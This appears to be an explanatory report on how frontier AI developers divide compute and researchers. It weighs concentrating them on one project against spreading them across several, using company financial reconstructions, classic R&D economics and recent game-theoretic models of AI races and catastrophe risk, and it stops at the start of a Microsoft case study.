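# Concentrating compute and researchers on one AI project: effects on competition and safety

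## How AI developers divide their compute and staff

Artificial intelligence companies train their models, and run them for users, on large numbers of specialised chips. Managers divide this computing capacity, known in the industry as *compute*, and their researchers' time among projects. Occasionally they move most of both onto one model or product and cut back the others. Microsoft made such a move in 1995, when it turned to the internet. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, made one in December 2025. Google's newest model had overtaken OpenAI's on independent benchmarks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

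A *refocusing* is a company's decision to concentrate its compute and researchers on one AI project. It may affect how hard rival companies compete, how many of them can stay near the front of the field, and how much effort goes into making models safe. These companies are mostly *frontier developers* (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), which build the most capable general models of their time.

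### What the chips do

*Inference* is running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Nearly all other compute is called *R&D compute*. Part of it goes to the *final training run*, which produces the model that the company releases. Thousands of chips run together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Developers usually follow this with *reinforcement-learning runs*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it based on its scores.

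Before any of that, researchers run many smaller trials to find out which ideas work and which still work at a larger scale. They also use existing models to generate synthetic training data, and they train models that are never released.

Safety research also needs chips, because much of it consists of experiments on models. In December 2023 an OpenAI safety team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, according to Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. More recently, the staff's own use of AI has taken up compute. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026, according to *Leading AI companies* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on the industry.

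AI developers divide a limited supply of compute between serving customers and running experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customer demand has consistently exceeded its supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can rent more at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit. Its total compute is therefore close to fixed over any one quarter, and the quickest way to give one project more is to take some from another. Other developers face the same limit. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but this was still not enough to meet full demand for compute, according to Axios'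 *AI's compute wars* (2026).

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the sales it loses by using chips for research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion of revenue, or close to seven dollars for each dollar of serving. If the customers it could not serve resembled the ones it did, each dollar of chip time that went to research cost it about seven dollars in immediate sales. Anthropic presumably accepts this loss because research produces the next model, without which customers would leave.

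Chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and moving a job from one company's chips to another's takes engineering work. Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on chips they operate, and the developers may be unable to switch those chips to research. Including or excluding these chips changes estimates of the two developers' compute by around 10 to 25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

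Developers face the same trade-off within R&D. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less compute than the run for the earlier GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. A larger final run would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure kept OpenAI from waiting.

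### How much goes to each use

Developers seldom publish how they split their compute, so outsiders rely heavily on Epoch AI's reconstructions. The best-known reconstruction covers OpenAI in 2024. Documents OpenAI had shown investors listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion of R&D compute.

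Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion in R&D compute had paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between early 2024 and early 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent per chip, using ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. The run would have cost about $130 million if every input were at its low end and about $1.2 billion if every input were at its high end, and the actual cost is very likely well within that range. All the final runs together cost around $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

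The investor documents date from September 2024 and contain a forecast for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI warns that they are not completely reliable. Later evidence is at least consistent with them. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's accounts, which Jacobs summarises in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. According to the accounts, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024, a category wider than compute, and its cost of revenue was $2.65 billion. Epoch AI's figures of $5 billion and $1.8 billion fit within those totals, which grew to $19.18 billion and $7.5 billion in 2025.

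One company in one year might still be an oddity. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the disclosures to repeat the exercise for Epoch AI. They took a year of R&D compute spending at each company ($141 million at MiniMax, $216 million at Z.ai) and matched it with the models that the company released over a window one quarter later, since the spending comes before the release. They then turned each model's training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, into dollars:

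cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for ordinary training and less for reinforcement learning. On a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $22 million. Because the inputs are uncertain, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations and reported the spread of results. In their central estimates, final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

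MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. For all three companies, the percentages measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments kept chips half as busy as final runs do, a final run with 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the arithmetic, which is still a minority.

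Anthropic's split is better documented because its prospectus can now be used to check earlier press reports. Epoch AI used those reports to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure and $12.65 billion for operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The press-based estimates were about 7% too low for compute and nearly a quarter too low for total expenses.

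| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion for paying customers, up to $0.6 billion for free users | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
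| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2026 row comes from Tom's Hardware's reading of the prospectus and counts Anthropic's internal use of Claude as R&D; the other rows come from Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year.

When managers shift compute to a favoured project, they mostly shift capacity for experiments, so the projects that lose compute also lose the means to test their ideas. A competitor can avoid some of this experimentation by copying. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications, from rumours, or by training on a leading model's answers, and so should spend a larger fraction of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not. The data cover only three companies and have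 wide error bars, so they cannot settle whether the prediction is right.

These breakdowns include safety research in R&D rather than listing it separately, so an outsider cannot tell from the accounts whether it grew or shrank.

### Staff, and who decides

AI developers spend less on wages than on chips. In the periods that Epoch AI tabulated, MiniMax spent about 15% of its expenses on staff and 45% on R&D compute, while Z.ai spent about 23% on staff and 59% on R&D compute. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous year.

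Many of these people do no research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that in March 2026 research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open positions and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Vacancies show whom a company wants to add, which can differ a good deal from whom it already employs. Comparisons of total headcount between companies are even less reliable, because Epoch AI counts only the main AI division at a company like Google but all of OpenAI, including support staff whose counterparts at Google work in other departments.

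The compute figures help explain why experienced researchers are scarce. Frontier research has many plausible directions, and finding the ones that work at scale takes billions of dollars of experiments. The people who ran those experiments know things that newcomers cannot learn from published papers, and only a handful of companies have had enough chips to give researchers this experience. Companies can pay to hire these researchers away from rivals, but they cannot quickly train new ones.

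AI tools have loosened part of this constraint. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and the agents that write code also use compute. If writing code now takes little staff time, the tighter limits are probably judgement about what to try and the compute to try it.

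Management therefore steers research mainly by allocating chips. At OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", in effect an allowance of chip time, before a project can start. The Irish Times also reports that some researchers outside the language-model teams have been refused. In 2024 OpenAI reset its compute budget every quarter, Kahn reports, and teams could ask for extra "flex" compute between the quarterly meetings. Safety teams used the same process as everyone else. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Tae Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about who gets it.

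Outsiders know little about how AI developers divide their compute and staff. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in early 2026 that long-term, foundational research accounts for the majority of the company's compute. That may well be true, but it depends on which experiments count as foundational, and OpenAI's own staff decide that.

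### Two kinds of concentration

Discussions of AI often mix two kinds of concentration. *Within-firm concentration* is high when one company puts most of its compute and researchers on one project or product line. *Market concentration* is high when a few companies hold most of an industry's sales, compute or skilled staff. Measured by compute, the AI industry is less concentrated than its publicity suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

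Compute can become more concentrated within companies while becoming less concentrated across the industry, or the reverse. In a hypothetical industry, four developers have 100 units of compute each, and each puts 40 units on its biggest project. If all four raise that to 80 and a fifth developer enters with 100 units, 80 of them on its biggest project, each original company is more concentrated internally, but the largest developer's share of the industry's compute falls from 25% to 20%. If instead two of the original four merge and no developer changes its allocation, the merged company has 200 units and keeps both big projects at 40 each. Each of those projects then gets 20% of the company's compute, down from 40% before the merger, but the company owns half of the industry's compute.

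| | Largest developer's share of all compute | Share of that developer's compute on its biggest project |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 40% |
| All refocus, a fifth developer enters | 20% | 80% |
| Two of the four merge | 50% | 20% |

When developers refocus on one project, the markets they leave can also become more concentrated. If three of four developers drop image generation to work on chatbots, the fourth has no competitors in image generation, even though each developer's share of total compute is unchanged.

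It is uncertain how refocusing affects the *race* between developers, meaning competition in which the reward for arriving first is so large that each developer goes faster than it would choose to alone. Brockman suggested in 2026 that the lab with the most compute will win if models keep improving fast and roughly in step, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. By that logic, a smaller company can match a larger one on a single model by giving little compute to anything else. The larger company might then speed up and refocus too, or one developer might pull far enough ahead that the others give up.

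The effect on the market is just as uncertain. Refocusing on one big project might keep more companies competing at the frontier, since each would need to fund only one. But it might also leave each abandoned field to one or two suppliers, and release researchers whom only the richest rivals can afford to hire.

Concentrating resources on one project also affects oversight, the ability of people inside or outside a company to see what it is building, judge it and stop it. An inspector has less to watch with one large project than with twenty small ones. But when a company commits most of its chips to that project, its safety researchers must ask for compute from the same executives who most need the project to succeed. It is unclear whether those executives will still listen to an objection that would delay it.

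## What economic models and experiments predict

Economists studied the choice between one research project and several for decades before AI developers faced it. They examined which option would bring an organisation to a result sooner or at lower cost. Models of races between AI developers, most of them from 2026, also include rivals and a danger that all the rivals share.

### One approach or several

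In the 1950s the US Air Force often had to choose among aircraft designs before anyone could know which would work. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, argued for starting several designs at once, while they were still cheap, and choosing among them later. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, gave a mathematical version of the argument, and a 1961 article brought it to other economists.

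Splitting a research budget across independent approaches can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose that a company's whole budget gives one approach a 50% chance of success, and that half the budget gives it 35%, because the first half usually adds more than the second. If the company funds two independent approaches with half the budget each, both fail with probability 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, so at least one succeeds about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the single approach.

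Splitting the budget between two independent approaches beats a single approach with a 50% chance of success only if each of the two has more than about a 29% chance. If half the budget gives each only a 25% chance, at least one succeeds 44% of the time, and the single approach is better. The advantage of splitting also shrinks if the two approaches tend to fail together. Suppose both rely on the same assumption, for instance that a certain kind of training data will be plentiful, and the assumption holds 60% of the time. Each approach can still have a 35% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to just under 50%.

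Nelson's own example in 1961 was a fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through its numbers. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests then show whether the design is a good one, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, or a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. With n prototypes in parallel, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ, so in millions of dollars

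expected cost = 10n + 50 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) + 100 × 0.6ⁿ

The expected cost is 10 + 20 + 60 = 90 with one prototype and 20 + 32 + 36 = 88 with two. The second prototype lowers the total because it cuts the chance of getting a poor design from 60% to 36%.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
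| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four in parallel | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Scherer added the last row. Nelson compared only prototypes that start together, but the Air Force could also build and test one, then start another only if the first turned out poor. This strategy is the cheapest in the table and the slowest. It beats two parallel prototypes only if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

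Scherer's wider results are consistent with this. Running more approaches in parallel is more worthwhile when success is worth more and when any single approach is less likely to work. Running projects in turn makes more sense if the results of one improve the odds of the next, while running them together makes more sense if teams working side by side learn from each other. Where a few successes are worth far more than the rest, as in much of AI research, a company should run more trials the cheaper each one is.

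Nelson's argument applies differently to two decisions that an AI developer usually combines when it refocuses: training one final model and trying fewer ideas. Nelson recommended parallel work for the early, cheap stages of development. Building several finished aircraft as a hedge would be too expensive, and an AI developer can likewise put its final training run behind one model without losing much variety. But final runs use only a small part of R&D compute, and most of the rest goes to trials. If a refocusing narrows the range of ideas under trial, it cuts parallel work at the stage where Nelson's argument for it is strongest. By this reasoning, a race should lead a developer to run more trials in parallel because each month is more valuable, although developers under pressure often do the opposite.

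### The case for a single bet

The opposing argument is that AI trials are often expensive, because a developer must train fairly large models to find out whether an idea still works in large models. Some ideas also help more at larger scale. The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, saves more compute the larger the training run, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the probability example, half the budget may be too little for a convincing test, in which case each half-funded approach's chance of success would fall below the 29% it needs.

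Epoch AI concluded that a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably could not keep up at the frontier. Copying published ideas helps both sides, and training on a stronger model's answers might cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A developer that splits its compute evenly among ten model programmes leaves each with roughly the same tenfold disadvantage against a rival that concentrates the same total on one. This comparison slightly overstates the disadvantage, because ten teams in one company share code and results.

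A failed idea wastes far more compute in a much larger training run, so the developers with the most compute may keep to proven methods while those with less try riskier ideas that could save compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that the best-equipped companies produced many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

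Concentrating on one AI project usually takes people as well as chips, and the classic warning about adding people is Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. When the work fell behind schedule, he added programmers, and he later concluded that they had delayed it further. The resulting rule, known as Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks blamed the habit of treating people and months as interchangeable.

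Adding engineers late in a project can delay it. Suppose ten engineers have four weeks of work left, or 40 person-weeks. Ten more join, who need three weeks to learn the project, and each takes up half of one experienced engineer's time while learning. During those three weeks the team finishes 15 person-weeks of work instead of 30. The remaining 25 take all twenty engineers another week and a quarter, so the project ends a quarter of a week later than if nobody had joined. If twelve weeks of work had remained, adding the ten engineers would have cut the schedule to just over eight weeks. Larger teams also have more to coordinate, since growing from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

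Brooks himself called his law an oversimplification, and it applies only in part to AI. Chips need no training period, and a researcher from the same company already knows its tools and much of its code. Moving chips and researchers to a project early may therefore speed it up. In the last weeks before a release, extra chips are probably useful and extra people less so. Brooks's account also omits the loss to the projects the researchers came from.

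### Why developers race

None of this work includes a rival who might finish first. Companies that spend heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to those that prioritize speed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also found limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this problem formally, and most later work builds on it. In the model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the more a team gains by finishing first, the weaker its reason to be careful.

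*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that the arrival ends in catastrophe. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms leads each firm to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

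The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

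A simplified example shows how firms can join a race that leaves them all worse off. Suppose that a firm gains 100 if it wins and loses 300 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Nine rivals are already racing. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if the firm stays out and 31% if it joins. Staying out is worth −0.30 × 300 = −90. Joining is worth −0.31 × 300, plus a one-in-ten chance of the prize in the 69% of cases without a catastrophe, which comes to −93 + 6.9 = −86.1. So the firm joins. Yet even a firm certain to win the race would expect 0.69 × 100 − 0.31 × 300 = −24, and all ten firms would be better off if none of them raced.

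The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on the critical number. More chips or money per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make its arrival safer, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety. Above the critical number, they can make it less safe. A tax or limit on compute could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market and improve it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

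If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed adds a competitor, but it can similarly encourage private developers to be more careful while offering a safer route to AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that these measures, like consolidation, improve welfare only in some environments. Their model still implies fairly clearly that, with the same total resources, fewer firms mean a slower and safer race. It leaves out the ordinary harms of concentration, such as higher prices, and the difficulty of overseeing one very powerful company.

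### A three-way race in numbers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the same forces. The model's "takeoff period" begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each of three developers spends 50% of its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety, and the rest on serving customers. The takeoff then takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any one developer eliminates the potential gains of all three.

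Slowing down delays arrival by less than one might expect. Compute doubles every six months in the model whatever the developers do, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every twelve. A developer that goes slowly does its later work with many more chips. If x is the share of compute that goes to research, the arrival date T in months satisfies

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

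At x = 50%, this gives T = 18 months. At x = 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586, and T is 22.1 months. Halving its research effort therefore delays a developer by only about four months.

Those months matter because safety research continues through them, and its results lower the danger at every later level of capability. Gan measures danger by the *hazard*, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it has not already occurred. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so the 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. The *value of a month*, V, is the reduction in H from one more month of delay. At 50% research V is 8.3%, so a month's delay by all three developers lowers H from about 1.39 to 1.30 and the probability from 75% to about 73%.

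A rule that binds every developer at once should slow them for as long as V is greater than the cost of waiting. Gan sets this at 0.25% a month, the rate r at which developers discount later income. A developer acting alone does a different sum. If one of N developers delays by a month, only its own part of the danger shrinks, so H falls by V ÷ N. It pays the full r, and it also lowers its odds of winning a commercial prize, which at the margin costs it κ(N − 1)π ÷ N. Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Multiplying through by N gives the hurdle that V must clear before the developer will wait:

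racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets κ at 7.5% a month, so a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize is worth three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, so π = 3 ÷ (3 + N).

| Developers (N) | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Racing hurdle, a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
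| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A single developer has no rival to beat, so it faces the same hurdle as three developers under a common rule and goes just as slowly. Its research share of 0.06% is close to a complete pause. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, which is easier to imagine in practice, the best research share would be 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe 47%.

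Most of the jump between one developer and two comes from the contest for the prize. But Gan did not measure κ, the strength of the prize's pull. He assumed that three developers race at 50% research, then chose the κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore cannot show that competition makes developers race, only how strong the prize's pull would have to be to explain a race that fast, given that discounting and the shared danger together supply only 0.75% a month. The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%.

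The table's results also depend on how danger grows with the number of developers. Gan assumes that, at a given research share, the industry's total danger is the same for two developers as for four. If each extra developer instead adds its own full danger, each may race less hard as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers. Gan also keeps each developer's compute the same when the number of developers changes, so going from three to two in the table removes a company and its chips, whereas a merger would leave the chips in use. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's resources fixed, so their model is the better guide to mergers.

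### Restraint by one developer

In Gan's model, if one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow a little, from 50% research to between 35% and 46%, and most of the danger remains.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same limit bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

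Compared with the 75% under an unrestrained race, one developer nearly stopping on its own achieves 27% of what a common rule would, without requiring its rivals to slow at all. If the prize were smaller relative to what each developer keeps anyway, a modest cut by one would lead the others to speed up. This is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, in which a credible commitment slows the rivals.

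Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces risk less than the size of the requirement suggests. If every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, all three would take compute from customers to raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed under the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

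Gan also found that developers would slow down as much as under a common rule if they all published their research findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would move the whole industry closer to danger, so each would weigh the whole danger against its own gain. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

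All of these numbers are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for catastrophic outcomes, though not for a race at full speed. Gan also ran a lower-risk case, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer's hurdle is then 1.7% a month instead of 8.3%, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. The contest explains less than half of the gap when averaged over both orders of calculation. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes 50% research a stable choice, so the model cannot reproduce the race it was built to explain.

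The developers in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep it throughout, so no developer can punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for waiting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a pause to a full race, and each firm sees what the other has built. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a steady pace. Danger begins only when the leading firm's technology passes this threshold.

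The results depend on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms pace themselves. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and waits there until safety or its rival catches up, while a firm that is behind races to close the gap. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs may depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

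Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when two firms race. If safety advances at half of racing speed, profits grow by 5% a year when both firms keep pace with safety. If racing also carries a hazard worth more than 5% a year, two equally advanced firms starting at the threshold are better off when both keep pace. That condition is not quite enough to keep them from racing, because each could still gain by pulling ahead alone. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both make keeping pace easier to sustain.

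Secrecy makes it harder for firms to restrain each other. A firm that can hide its newest model until release can build a lead before its rival can respond, so it gains more by breaking away. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) found the opposite, that danger increases when teams know more about each other's progress. The results probably differ because teams in the 2016 model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners, whereas firms that interact repeatedly can use the same knowledge to hold each other back.

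Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy a risky AI system. The advantage of being first can lead them to deploy earlier than would maximise their joint profit. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, and then too few enter. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

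### What people do in a race

Few experiments have tested these predictions on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned players more each round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

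According to Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they were tied. A winner who had played Unsafe then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser kept the smaller payments from each round and ran no such risk.

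Under these rules, a player can gain a lot by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get about 59 each, half the prize plus 9 for the rounds. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. Even where the maximum risk is 90%, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected total is still 99. It is therefore not surprising that participants in every group often chose Unsafe.

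Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The most reliable pattern was imitation. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had nearly twice the odds of choosing it next.

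Position in the race mattered too, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in a version of the analysis that ignores first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves showed no such caution when ahead. These patterns come from a search made after the planned tests failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

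The experiment always had two players, so it cannot test the economic models' central prediction that more competitors bring more danger. Pham and colleagues had AI models play the game in groups of up to five and found that the effect of adding competitors varied from one AI model to another. Several could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected winnings, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

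Structural biology offers evidence from real work, because scientists there compete to be first to publish the shape of a protein. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this competition in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. They found that the most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists finished those structures faster and less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused at least some of the loss in quality. A poorly solved protein structure harms far fewer people than an unsafe AI model might, and other scientists can redo it. Still, these were professionals with reputations to protect, working on projects that lasted months or years, and they gave up quality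 for speed when they had rivals.

### Firms and the projects inside them

In the race models, each developer is a single project with one speed, or one division of resources between speed and safety. A company that closes three of its four research programmes and moves everyone to the fourth still uses the same share of its compute for research, so nothing in Gan's model changes. The model can be applied to refocusing by treating only the favoured project as the frontier. If refocusing raises that project's share of compute from 25% to 50%, its arrival time under Gan's formula falls from 22.1 months to 18. That gain of about four months is probably an upper limit, because some of what the closed programmes were learning would also have helped the frontier project.

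Economists have modeled firms with several projects. *The road not taken* (2016) describes an industry in which each firm chooses a set of research projects, and examines how the number of firms changes the industry's overall mix of projects. It does not include a race that risks a shared catastrophe, and the models that do leave out the mix of projects.

The missing combination matters because Nelson's argument applies to an industry as well as to a company. He warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts", since rivals who duplicate each other's work are also running approaches in parallel. Suppose four developers each pursue a single approach with a 50% chance of success. If the approaches are independent, at least one developer succeeds 94% of the time, so the industry loses little from each company pursuing only one. If all four refocus on the same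 approach, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that any succeeds falls to 50%. Their technologies would also be more alike, and Choi and colleagues expect competition to push companies into deploying too early under that condition.

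## Microsoft's turns to the internet in 1995 and to security in 2002

Microsoft turned much of the company towards a single goal twice in seven years. In 1995 Bill Gates, then its chief executive, turned it towards the internet to stop a rival. In 2002 he had Windows engineers stop adding features and look for security flaws. An antitrust trial made many internal e-mails from the 1995 effort public. Most of what outsiders know about the 2002 effort comes from Microsoft and people who worked there, so those accounts deserve more caution.

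### A browser that threatened Windows

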